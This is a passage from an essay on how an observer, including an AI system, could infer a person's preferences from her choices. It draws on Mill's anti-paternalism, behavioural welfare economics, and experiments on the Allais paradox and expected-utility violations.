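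It still requires someone to set a value on A, the harm of overruling an adult who was able to decide. Many people would call that a wrong done to her and refuse to trade it off against medical benefits. In the bridge passage, Mill makes no allowance for higher stakes, although the fall could kill the man. He says the man should only be warned whenever the accident is less than certain, unless he is a child or can't reflect properly.

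### Is she the best judge, or is it simply her choice?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill gives two explicit reasons for not forcing people to act for their own good. Rulers will abuse the power, and even well-meaning rulers will misjudge what is good for someone who knows her own life better than they do. These are good reasons not to give governments such a general power, but they are not objections to an intervention that actually makes a person better off.

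Mill nevertheless allows no exceptions to the rule in the cases it covers. This is surprising in a utilitarian, who judges actions and rules by how much happiness they produce. Scholars call this the absolutism problem, and their solutions have very different consequences for a machine that understands someone better than she understands herself.

Turner (2013), in *The absolutism problem in On Liberty*, defends what he calls the competence view. According to this view, Mill thinks authority over any area of life should go to whoever is likely to judge best in it. The best judge of an adult's own good is likely to be the adult herself, who knows more about her feelings and circumstances than anyone else and cares more about the result. She will often be wrong, but before anyone knows how a decision will turn out, it would be irrational to hand it to someone more likely to get it wrong. In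 *The Argument of Mill's On Liberty*, Turner fits these claims into a broader reading of *On Liberty* as an exercise in designing institutions, like Mill's writings on representative government.

Riley (2024), in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, objects that this makes her authority depend on how her judgment compares with other people's, and theirs will sometimes be better. Turner concedes, in a passage Riley quotes, that ordinary rational adults are not always the best judges of their own good. Riley replies that Mill knew this. He wrote freely about people's folly and bad taste, but still denied that anyone could tell an adult what to do with her own life. On Riley's reading, she has a right to choose, so other people may not force her even if they think her a fool or would choose better for her.

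Riley then has to explain how a utilitarian could defend such a right. He first counts a person's freedom to choose as part of the outcome, along with everything that follows from her choice. Next, he interprets Mill's claim that some pleasures are higher in kind to mean that they are infinitely more valuable than lower ones. The security of living in a society that protects one's rights, he argues, belongs to the highest kind, so no amount of ordinary benefit can make up for violating her right to choose.

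Infinite value causes problems when there is uncertainty about what a person knows or whether they are competent. If A in the formula above is infinitely larger than H, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and doctors should never override anyone who has even a tiny chance of being competent. The official couldn't seize the man on the bridge either, because there is always some chance that the man knows the bridge is unsafe and has a reason to cross anyway. Riley might answer that holding someone back for a moment violates no right. Still, one can accept his reading of Mill as defending a right to choose without giving that right infinite weight.

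### A machine that judges better than she does

Suppose a system has studied years of a woman's messages, spending and health records. Out of 100 decisions about her own life, she picks the option that is better for her 70 times, and the system would pick it 90 times. On Turner's reading, authority over these decisions should go to whoever judges best, which is now the system. On Riley's reading, the system may show her its prediction and argue with her, but she still makes all 100 decisions.

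Mill thought a person should decide for herself partly because she cares most about the result, and a company that runs a system to decide for her may care more about what she buys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a further argument in Mill's account of happiness. If using her own judgement is part of what makes her life good, she loses something whenever somebody else decides for her, even if they choose well. The system would then have to choose enough better than she does to make up for that loss. A loyal and accurate enough system could still do that, and Turner's principle would then favour handing it the decision.

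The scores of 70 and 90 also depend on someone knowing which option was better for her. One could count as correct the decisions she approves of a year later, or those that maximise her expected utility once an economist has removed her biases. The two methods might rank her and the system differently. Turner's comparison therefore requires choosing a benchmark first, whereas a right to choose does not. But that right only settles who decides, so it doesn't help a system that has to guess what she wants when she is not there to ask.

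### Did Mill underestimate human error?

Cass Sunstein thinks that Mill's principle rests on an outdated picture of how people choose, because psychologists have learned a great deal about human error since Mill's time. Sunstein argues that in some situations people are so prone to error that intervening would improve their lives. The philosopher Sarah Conly goes further and defends outright bans when people choose poor means to their own ends.

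Part of this criticism does not apply to Mill. He described people who are rash, obstinate and conceited, and who cannot live within their means, so he did not assume that adults choose well. On Riley's reading, new evidence that they choose badly does not weaken their right to choose. The evidence is a bigger problem for Turner's reading, which depends on the claim that adults choose better for themselves than anyone else would.

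The evidence is also mostly about averages. Mill warned that outsiders who interfere with a person's private choices must rely on general presumptions, which they may easily misapply to that person's case. A correction based on the typical patient's loss aversion gave the wrong answer for a patient who gives losses no extra weight. Many of the experiments also measure errors against expected utility, a stronger standard than Mill's, so they can show that people who meet Mill's threshold are choosing badly only if one already accepts that standard.

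A smoker who has tried to quit five times is a harder case for Mill. She is sober and well informed, so her choice to smoke each cigarette stands. But she says herself that smoking is a mistake, so nobody needs the axioms of expected utility to identify one, and Conly can argue that a ban would give her what she wants. Mill allows other people to encourage her and strengthen her will, and she could ask a friend to hide her cigarettes. If she never asks, she goes on smoking under the competence standard, and its defenders have to accept this if they don't want others to decide which of her wishes counts.

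Some scholars think Sunstein has less reason to disagree with Mill than he supposes, because Mill was a soft paternalist. Philosophers following Joel Feinberg use "soft paternalism" to mean interfering with acts that are not fully voluntary, such as those of a child or a delirious man, and the bridge case fits this meaning well. Economists use the term for policies that steer people towards what is good for them while limiting their freedom little or not at all, such as a warning label or a default they can easily change.

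Warning labels are compatible with *On Liberty*, since Mill recommends one himself. The economists' meaning fits less well with his view of alcohol taxes. He judged such a tax by its purpose, and in principle he objected to a low tax meant to discourage drinking as much as to a ban. Someone who accepts an intervention because its burden is small enough disagrees with him on this point.

Automatic enrolment in a pension plan is harder to classify. It forces nobody to save, but it works largely because people don't think about it, and Mill believed that the ability to choose weakens without use. Those who read him as a soft paternalist answer that people gladly leave some decisions to doctors, bankers and waiters when they have too many to make. This is true, but an employee who never noticed that she had joined the plan has not decided to delegate the way a diner does when he asks the waiter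 to choose.

### Turning the standard into an inference

An observer who wanted to infer preferences using Mill's standard could work through a person's choices as follows.

| Step | What Mill supplies | What the translation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the choices that concern only her | Her authority covers these choices | Using the limits of her authority to select evidence |
| Set aside choices made in an impaired state | Other people may step in when she can't reflect | Treating those choices as no evidence of what she wants |
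| Correct false beliefs | The man on the bridge does not desire to fall | Estimating what she believed when she chose |
| Leave the rest alone | A foolish choice stands | Treating a choice that stands as a sign of what she prefers |

The last step adds the most. A choice stands when nobody may overrule it, and it can stand even if the person who made it thinks it was foolish. Mill comes closest to the observer's assumption when he remarks that a voluntary choice is evidence that the thing chosen is desirable or at least endurable. A woman who takes a dull job shows that she can put up with it, but she may have wanted a different one.

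In symbols, let C be the choices that remain after the observer has removed those made in an impaired state and those that concern other people. For each remaining choice cᵢ, let bᵢ be what she believed about her options. The probability of her remaining choices, if her reward function is R, is then

$$P(\text{choices} \mid R) = \prod_{i \in C} P(c_i \mid R, b_i)$$

The product assumes that, given R and her beliefs, one choice doesn't affect another. The observer also needs a rule for the probability of each choice. Mill offers none, so we can reuse the earlier assumption that a person picks the food she prefers 80% of the time.

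Suppose that on two of her eight donut evenings, the donut eater wrongly thought the salad bar had closed, and on two others she was too drunk to think about what she was eating. The first two evenings show that she prefers a donut to no dinner, but not how she ranks donuts against salad. Excluding all four evenings leaves four donuts and two salads, and the odds that she prefers donuts fall from 4,096:1 to (0.8/0.2)², or 16:1.

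She might also walk past the donut shop on all eight of those evenings and go straight home on the other two. If the smell of donuts puts her in a state of excitement that stops her reflecting, the observer should drop all eight donut evenings. Only the two salads remain, and the odds become 16 to 1 that she prefers salad. The observer's conclusion now depends on whether ordinary temptation counts as an impairment. Under the Mental Capacity Act, it would almost certainly count as a normal part of adult life, and the observer would keep the eight evenings. Mill's phrase could support either answer, though his opposition to limiting the number of pubs suggests that he didn't think temptation alone made people unfit to choose.

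The observer also has to judge her state without looking at what she chose. Otherwise, a health enthusiast could call her impaired whenever she bought a donut and always conclude that she preferred salad. The rule on unwise decisions prevents the same error in law. Here the route she walked is separate evidence, but it matches her dinners so exactly that the ten evenings can't show whether the smell made any difference. To find out, the observer would need to see some evenings when she passed the shop but still went home for salad.

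### What the procedure cannot supply

The procedure may not produce a utility function. If your three preferences in the dean's office all stand, they form a cycle, and no single utility function can represent them. Mill didn't need such a function, because he left each decision to you when it came up. But a system that has to choose a contract for you needs a way to compare the options. It could rely on the comparisons that your competent choices never contradict and ask you about the rest. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a similar choice relation.

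The employee who keeps whichever pension fund is already ticked causes a similar problem. She is an adult, she has read about both funds, and her judgment is unimpaired. Both choices therefore stand, and the observer is left with fund A on one form and fund B on the other. The procedure cannot discount the effect of the tick, because the tick neither deceives nor impairs her. An observer who wants to remove that effect must return to a stronger benchmark.

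The restriction to choices about oneself also excludes much of the data that AI developers use. In RLHF, raters compare answers that a model will later give to other people. A rater may be competent, but Mill's principle gives her no authority over what a stranger should hear. Her comparisons might still be good evidence of what makes an answer helpful, but developers would have to defend that claim on other grounds.

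The procedure needs a normative assumption about competence, just as the others need one about random error or expected utility. An observer can't infer this assumption from behaviour alone, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a woman who passes every test of understanding might still be an anti-rational agent who always chooses what she likes least. An observer who treats her as competent assumes that people who understand their options tend to use that understanding to get what they want.

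Mill himself set the threshold for competence badly. Besides children and delirious people, he excluded whole societies that he considered backward, and he thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern them if it improved them. Few people would now defend that judgement, and nothing in his list of conditions would have corrected it. A designer today could make a similar error by treating poor English or little schooling as evidence that a user can't decide for herself. Economists can measure how well people understand a financial decision, but someone still has to decide how much understanding is enough.

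## The view that there is no rational preference underneath to recover

A person can fully understand a decision and still answer differently depending on how the question is put. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked students to value a coffee mug. Some students chose between receiving the mug and receiving various sums of money. Others were given the mug and said which of the same sums they would sell it back for. Everyone could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers.

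Owning a mug for a few minutes doesn't seem like a good reason to value it twice as much. But this doesn't show whether the sellers' figure is too high or the choosers' too low. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that there may be no correct figure for an observer to recover.

People who hold this view accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. In some energy markets, suppliers sell an identical product at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. This is a mistake because anyone buying a given amount of energy would rather pay less for it. But no ranking of a mug against money, or of cake against fruit, holds regardless of what the customer thinks.

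### The agent inside the shell

According to Infante and colleagues, economists who purify preferences implicitly model a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell. The shell's faults include inattention, poor calculation and weak self-control. In this model, a person without these faults would choose as the inner agent prefers.

Their main objection is that nobody has given a psychological account of the inner agent. Economists explain inconsistent choices by attention and emotion, and assume that people would choose consistently if these stopped interfering. But the same psychology lies behind all of a person's choices. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. More of them picked unhealthy snacks when they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than when they chose after lunch.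 How much attention they paid to hunger explains the healthy choices after lunch as well as the unhealthy ones in the afternoon, and neither explanation needs an inner agent.

Some psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking. Infante and colleagues argue that slow thinking should not be assumed to be the missing agent. They say it evolved later and seems mainly to help when fast thinking runs into difficulty. Nothing in the theory implies that slow thinking could produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

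Infante and colleagues make a similar point about using prospect theory to correct patients' answers. The analyst treats a patient as if she had misjudged the probabilities, but the analyst has just told her what they are. Her answers depart from expected utility, but that doesn't identify any step where her reasoning went wrong. Infante and colleagues would still let a doctor use such a correction to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. They compare it to assigning one home address to someone who has two, so that the data fit an economist's model. The doctor would be simplifying the patient's answers and could not claim to have discovered what she really wants.

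### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Joe chooses cake when the cake is at the front of the cafeteria counter, and fruit when the fruit is at the front. The cafeteria's director wants to put whichever Joe really prefers at the front. Under Thaler and Sunstein's test, she should ask what he would choose with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and full self-control.

Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but otherwise shares Joe's tastes and feelings. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. To choose between them, he also needs to know how much health is worth a given amount of pleasure. Suppose nothing he knows or values settles this. He still feels inclined towards whichever dish is at the front, as Joe does, and he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by acting on that inclination.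 His choices then still depend on the display, even though he makes none of Joe's errors.

Even if a truly rational person would settle on one of the dishes, arbitrarily if necessary, and stick to it, the director could not learn what Joe already wanted from an arbitrary decision by SuperReasoner. A person also doesn't need a ranking to be safe from money pumps. Someone who never trades keeps the mug if she has the mug and the money if she has the money. No trader can exploit her, even though no ranking of the two explains both choices.

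The thought experiment assumes that Joe's values don't settle the choice. If they did, as they may for many choices, SuperReasoner would take the fruit wherever it was placed. The example shows that purification can fail even when the economist removes every error, but not how often it fails.

### Hausman's defence and Thoma's repair

The most detailed defence of purification that Infante and colleagues discuss comes from a 2012 book by Hausman. He defines a preference as a person's ranking of the options after she has considered everything she thinks is relevant to how much she values them. This ranking can be mistaken if inattention, overconfidence or addiction distorted her thinking. He also denies that satisfying a person's preferences is what makes her life go well. In his view, her preferences are usually good evidence of what benefits her, and purification is meant to improve that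 evidence.

This makes purification more modest. If Joe wrongly believes that the fruit is stale, an economist can correct for that belief without claiming that he has a hidden ranking of every lunch. But Hausman accepts that a person can reason soundly without ranking every pair of options. If Joe reasons soundly and still doesn't rank cake against fruit, his choice depends on the display, and the economist can't infer from it which dish is better for him.

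Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, asks whether economists can still measure welfare by people's own aims. She begins with a dilemma about hidden preferences. If they are actual states of mind, people who choose inconsistently are always acting against a judgement they have already made. That may describe a smoker who is trying to quit, but not a student who asks more for a mug she owns than she would have paid for it. If hidden preferences are instead what a person would want under better conditions, they may have little to do with what that person wants now. Thoma imagines that if she had all publicly available information, she would no longer want to read or learn, so her preferences in that state would be no guide to what she wants to read today.

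Her solution is to start from a person's desires about features of the options, such as taste, health and price. People combine these desires into an overall preference only when they have to choose. A choice is mistaken if it serves the chooser's own desires badly, as when Joe wants a healthy lunch but misreads the label. But his desires may be too vague to determine a single ranking, so cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday could both be acceptable ways to balance health and pleasure.

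People can make mistakes even if they have no hidden ranking. An observer would still have to find out their underlying desires, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone can't reveal these, just as it can't reveal preferences.

### Could brain data settle what someone wants?

Zhu (2026) argues in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* that brain data can help show how a person decides, but not which of her wants should count. The paper is conceptual and reports no new measurements.

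Researchers must first establish what a signal represents. The best-known example is dopamine. In classic conditioning experiments, dopamine neurons fire in a burst when an animal receives an unexpected reward. Once the animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, they fire at the cue instead, and if the reward then fails to arrive, their firing drops below its usual level. The signal therefore seems to track the difference between the reward the animal expected and the one it got, which is different from how good the reward is for the animal. Zhu notes that the link is less certain for more complicated choices.

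Brain data could still distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. One account of smoking is that a smoker weighs the future costs and decides that smoking is worth it. Another is that sights and smells associated with cigarettes trigger a choice against her long-run interests. Both accounts can predict the same history of smoking, the same response to an expected price rise and the same stated wish to stop. Zhu proves that, under certain assumptions, brain measurements can distinguish two such accounts if and only if the accounts predict different brain signals for the same choices. Existing studies of adolescent smokers don't meet these assumptions, and the proof doesn't show that a scanner could detect the difference.

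Even a perfect scanner would leave the normative question open. Zhu uses a model in which a person acts on a mixture of two utilities:

$$U = \lambda\,u_L + (1-\lambda)\,u_S$$

Here u_L is her long-run utility, u_S is her short-run utility, and λ is the weight she gives to the long run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cigarette is worth −4 to her in the long run and +6 in the short run, and that not smoking is worth 0. When λ is 0.8, the cigarette is worth −3.2 + 1.2 = −2, and she refuses it. If the sight of a packet lowers λ to 0.4, the cigarette is worth −1.6 + 3.6 = +2, and she smokes it.

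A shop that hides its cigarettes keeps λ high, so she doesn't smoke. This leaves her 4 better off by her long-run utility but 6 worse off by her short-run utility. A scanner might measure λ and both utilities exactly, but an economist would still have to choose which utility to count. That choice doesn't affect her behaviour or brain activity, so measuring them can't show that the economist chose correctly. Zhu makes the same point about AI systems trained on human feedback. The learned reward is a quantity inside the system, and developers need a separate argument that it measures what is good for users.

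### Ranking only what choices agree on

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose ranking options by a person's choices without trying to recover an underlying preference. Option x ranks above option y, written xP\*y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. An observer has to check this for every set of options and every admissible condition, such as each way of arranging the counter.

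Suppose the cafeteria also sells a stale sandwich, and Joe chooses as follows.

| What is on offer | Display favours cake | Display favours fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Cake and fruit | Cake | Fruit |
| Cake and sandwich | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit and sandwich | Fruit | Fruit |
| All three | Cake | Fruit |

He never takes the sandwich when he could have cake or fruit, so both rank above it. When cake and fruit are both available, he sometimes takes the cake and sometimes the fruit, so neither ranks above the other. This is a gap in the ranking, like the one between the teaching and nursing jobs, rather than indifference.

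The relation also breaks up cycles like the one in the dean's office, where you preferred contract A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose the dean offers you all three at once and you take A. You have now chosen A when C was available, so C no longer ranks above A, and the two are unranked. A still ranks above B, and B above C. Taking B or C would also break the cycle, because each contract was the worse one in one of your three preferences. More generally, Bernheim and Rangel show that, under weak assumptions, the relation never forms a cycle. Any finite set of options therefore contains at least one that no other option ranks above, and here that is A. They also show that no other standard can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

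An incomplete ranking is enough for many decisions. A system ordering lunch for Joe can rule out the sandwich, then ask him whether he wants cake or fruit. If it can't ask, the ranking gives it no reason to pick one over the other, and wouldn't stop a company from programming the system to order whichever earns more. If the system makes a series of swaps for Joe, it can protect him from a loss by following Thornley's rule of refusing any option that ranks below one it has already given up.

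A bigger practical problem is that the rule ranks cake above the sandwich only if Joe never picks the sandwich when he could have had cake. Suppose he does so by accident on 1% of those days. Over 300 such lunches, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A single accident would make an observer who applied the rule literally lose the ranking, even though Joe chose the cake about 297 times. To keep it, the observer needs a way to exclude accidents.

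### Which conditions are admissible?

Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to exclude choices made under conditions that impair a person's ability to attend to information, process it, or carry out a decision. Excluding choices can only add to the ranking, because fewer are left to conflict. But the result depends on which ones the observer excludes. An observer who thinks a prominent cake distracts Joe from his health will exclude the column of the table that favours cake, and so rank the fruit above it. If the observer thinks instead that prominent fruit makes Joe feel guilty, excluding the other column gives the opposite ranking.

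Bernheim later proposed a narrower test, which Thoma defends. Under this test, a choice is a mistake only if the person acted on a description of the options that conflicts with information she had, and would have chosen differently without that conflict. Joe knows which dish is cake and which is fruit, so both columns stay, and the two dishes remain unranked. The employee who keeps whichever pension fund is already ticked also makes no mistake, unless she has misunderstood what the funds are.

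The narrower test still relies on a benchmark, but a weaker one than expected utility. It requires people to describe their options in line with their information, but not to have complete or consistent preferences. It resembles the part of Mill's standard that covers the man on the unsafe bridge, except that the man may have had no information about the danger.

We also need a reason to think that a choice someone makes in every condition is good for her. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* lists as an advantage that the method needs no assumptions about underlying objectives that might be impossible to verify. On Thoma's interpretation, though, the method works because of those objectives. When someone makes the same choice in every condition, her desires are probably clear enough to determine that choice, and when her choices vary, her desires probably aren't clear enough. This is a plausible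 reason to trust consistent choices, but it is another normative assumption, since an anti-rational person would choose consistently too.

Thoma's account respects a person's aims but lets economists overrule mistaken choices about how to achieve them. She still has a doubt about this distinction. If we defer to people who are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, she asks, why shouldn't we also defer to them about the means?

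### Valuing opportunities

Sugden proposes ranking sets of options instead of ranking cake against fruit. Under his opportunity criterion, a person gains whenever she can choose from everything she had before and something more. A cafeteria that adds fruit to a counter of cakes gives Joe an opportunity, even if he never takes the fruit. The criterion doesn't require his choices to be consistent.

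Qizilbash (2021), in *Reconciling the liberal tradition in normative economics*, describes how far Sugden's approach departs from ordinary welfare economics. Sugden asks what each citizen could accept as being in her own interests, instead of judging arrangements by how much welfare they produce or from the point of view of an impartial planner. Citizens who know that their choices vary with how options are displayed might still want public officials to respect those choices.

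The criterion leaves most comparisons open. Three foods can make seven menus, which form 21 pairs, and one menu contains the other in 12 of those pairs. With ten foods, this is true of only about 11% of pairs. The criterion doesn't help the cafeteria's director either, because Joe can choose from the same dishes whichever she puts at the front.

The claim that more options are always a gain is itself a normative assumption, and some people would reject it for themselves. Kőszegi and Rabin's candy eater may be happier where there are only apples. Sugden could reply that someone might offer her a place without candy as one more option. But she would be too embarrassed to take it, so the offer would not help her.

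Designers who used the criterion would also have to decide what counts as available. If a shopping app moved salad to the ninth page of results, every item would still be on sale, but few customers would find the salad. Designers who said salad was no longer really available would be relying on a view about how much searching people can reasonably do.

### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the claim that people construct their preferences. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and then acts. The second step may fail. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political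 freedom. She may be unable to say that either option is better or that the two are equally good.

They therefore propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and use what it learns about a person's preferences within those norms. For narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people can usually say how much quality or comfort is worth to them, so a reward function may be good enough. A general assistant should recognise that some choices are hard. It should help the person thinking of emigrating to understand both countries, without pretending to know which is better for her.

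This proposal also changes how we should understand RLHF. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than say what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers already teach models approximate norms, though they describe the method as learning preferences. If so, raters don't need authority over what strangers should hear, but someone has to justify the norms the raters apply.

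When a person's preference is unclear, a helper's role can settle what the helper should do. A waiter brings the donut eater whatever she orders, while a dietitian she hired to help her eat better may ask whether she is sure. Both can do their jobs well without knowing whether she would prefer salad if she weren't tempted.

But the norms reintroduce a benchmark for mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant respects a person's values, which can take priority over her immediate requests. To follow this norm, the assistant must recognize when a request conflicts with her values, which is close to deciding when she has made a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the content of the norms to agreement among the people affected. Those people might agree more easily on what an assistant may do than on what the donut eater really wants. They could decide, for example, that an assistant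 ordering dinner while she is unreachable should repeat her last order. She would then get a donut on most evenings, and anyone who thinks she really prefers salad would have to argue for a different rule.

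## Whether departures from expected utility are mistakes by people's own judgement

The expected utility standard counts every violation of its axioms as a mistake, but many of these violations are not mistakes by Mill's standard. Experimenters have tried to settle this disagreement by showing people their own violations and asking whether they want to choose again. If people gladly change their answers, an observer who corrects them is only applying a standard they already accept.

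The most famous violation of expected utility theory comes from a 1952 conference in Paris. The economist Maurice Allais gave a pair of choices to Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, and Savage's answers were inconsistent with it.

### Two choices about a million dollars

In the first choice, option A is $1 million for certain. Option B is a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second choice, option C is an 11% chance of $1 million and option D is a 10% chance of $5 million. Both otherwise pay nothing.

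Many people choose A and D. They don't want to risk a certain million, but when they will probably win nothing either way, they would rather have the bigger prize than one more chance in a hundred of winning.

No utility function fits both choices. Write u(1) for the utility of $1 million, and so on. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must have

$$u(1) \;>\; 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

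Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives

$$0.11\,u(1) \;>\; 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and adding 0.89 u(0) to both sides gives

$$0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0) \;>\; 0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0)$$

The left side is now the expected utility of C and the right side is that of D. So anyone who prefers A must also prefer C, whatever utility she assigns to each amount of money. If nothing has utility 0 and $5 million has utility 1, choosing A means that $1 million has a utility above 10/11 for her, and choosing D means that it has a utility below 10/11.

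A lottery with 100 tickets shows why the two choices are so closely related.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | Nothing | $5 million |
| C | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million |

Tickets 1 to 89 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If we cover that column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a relative of the independence axiom, people should ignore outcomes that they will get whichever option they take. When Savage set out his choices this way, he reversed his choice between C and D and wrote that he had corrected an error.

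Allais thought there was no error. The first 89 tickets make A a certainty, and someone who takes B and draws ticket 90 has given up a sure million. The contradiction would disappear if we counted "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". The observer then has to decide whether to allow the new description, as with the polite guest's last apple.

Lara Buchak defends the common pattern without adding new outcomes. In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), she answers critics of her risk-weighted expected utility theory, which lets people give extra weight to how badly a gamble might turn out. To value a gamble, we start with the utility of its worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose instead that r(p) = p², and that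 the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so the woman takes A. C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so the woman takes D. Both choices follow from one consistent attitude to risk.

Savage's change of mind doesn't show that he had preferred C all along, because he could have become consistent by switching from A to B instead. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) find his reasoning sound as a way of correcting oneself, but deny that it supports economists who claim to identify a person's latent preferences.

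### Asking people to think again

Allais wanted to use experiments to find out whether the subjects were rational, instead of judging them against a theory chosen in advance. Mongin (2019) describes how a few researchers in the 1970s followed this suggestion by asking people why they chose as they did, and recommends that decision theorists revive the method.

In the best known of these experiments, from 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices. They then showed each person a written argument for the position they had rejected, Savage's or Allais's, and let them choose again. Few people changed their minds, and violating Savage's principle remained the most common response. However, the sample was small and the payoffs were hypothetical.

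Experimenters at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and small real payments. Before reading an argument, 60 people violated the principle, and afterwards 61 did, but 65 people had switched. Of the 60 who had violated it, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 violated it after reading Allais's. If the experimenters had shown only Savage's argument, they could have reported that just over half of the violators had corrected a mistake.

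The kind of violation also changed. At first, people broke the principle about equally often in Allais's direction and in the opposite one, which means taking the riskier option first and the safer one second. After the arguments, 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 showed the opposite. Nobody has offered a good reason for the opposite pattern, and most people who had shown it dropped it when they read the case for consistency, so it was probably a mistake by their own judgement. But many people found Allais's pattern more convincing once they had heard a defence of it.

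### Choosing the rule first

People may change their answers because an expert has just told them they were wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by asking people which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any violations. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for lotteries. They could let the rule choose for them or make the choice themselves, and either decision could affect their pay.

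About 85% of participants chose to follow each of the six standard rules. Only 11% chose the reversed versions, such as "if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you prefer Z to X", so participants weren't simply agreeing with everything. They then made 33 choices between lotteries. Those who had chosen a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When their choices conflicted with a rule they had chosen, they could change the choices, drop the rule or keep both.

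| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people made some other change, which often still left a conflict. Branch independence is the closest of these rules to Savage's principle. It requires that a person's choice between two gambles stay the same when an outcome they share is replaced in both by another. Dominance requires a person to pick one gamble over another if it gives a better chance of beating any given prize.

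The results for transitivity are good evidence that many people regard cycles as mistakes, because participants usually changed their choices to fit the rule and seldom gave it up. So in the dean's office, you might well want to change one of your three preferences.

The evidence is much weaker for independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a second experiment with 500 people online, limited to that axiom and its reverse. People who had chosen independence and then broken it changed their choices to fit it in 31% of cases, and the rate was the same for people who had chosen the reversed rule and then broken it. The reversed rule is absurd, so changing choices to fit it can't show that the original choices were mistakes. The people who chose it understood the instructions less well, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. But the result suggests that picking any rule puts some pressure on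 people to obey it.

Scores on a short test of careful thinking support the same conclusion. Online participants who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop the axiom (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. If violations of independence were slips that careful thought would correct, we would expect higher scorers to side with the axiom more often than lower scorers.

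Refusing to revise doesn't prove that someone stands by her choice either. Dominance was the most popular rule, and it is hard to imagine a good reason for wanting a worse chance of every prize, yet people left almost half of their violations of it in place. Some may not have understood the explanation, and others were probably tired, since people left more conflicts alone towards the end of the session.

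The experiments therefore give only limited help to an observer who sees nothing but people's choices. Nielsen told Caltech that economists need to consider the principles people like and the mistakes they make, as well as what they choose. This observer can't see which principles a person likes.

### The patterns of prospect theory without any risk

Another way to test whether a pattern reflects attitudes to risk is to remove the risk and see whether the pattern disappears. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value lotteries in which the experimenter opens one of 100 boxes at random and pays what is inside. The same people also valued a "mirror" of each lottery, which has the same boxes but pays their average. In one lottery, 90 boxes contain $25 and ten are empty. Its mirror pays 0.9 × $25 = $22.50 for certain, so anyone who would exchange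 the mirror for $19 is giving up $3.50.

Prospect theory predicts a fourfold pattern in how people value lotteries. They overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones. They also pay too much to avoid an unlikely loss and take gambles to escape a likely one. The usual explanation is that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. That explanation can't apply to mirrors, which have no probabilities.

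In the main experiment, with 184 people online, the fourfold pattern was still about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. If 50 boxes each take $10 from you and 50 each give you $14, the mirror pays you the average, which is $2 for certain. A person who demands more than $14 in the gain boxes before accepting is therefore turning down a certain $2.

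People who showed the patterns strongly in lotteries also tended to do so in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62, and three-quarters said they had used the same or similar strategies for both. Cutting the number of boxes from 100 to four, which makes the sums much easier, changed little. Oprea concludes that people avoid the effort of working out what a complicated object is worth to them and use rough approximations instead. On this account, the patterns are mostly mistakes, and policymakers shouldn't treat them as preferences. Oprea allows that people may have attitudes to risk or loss, but argues that their valuations of lotteries are an unreliable guide to them.

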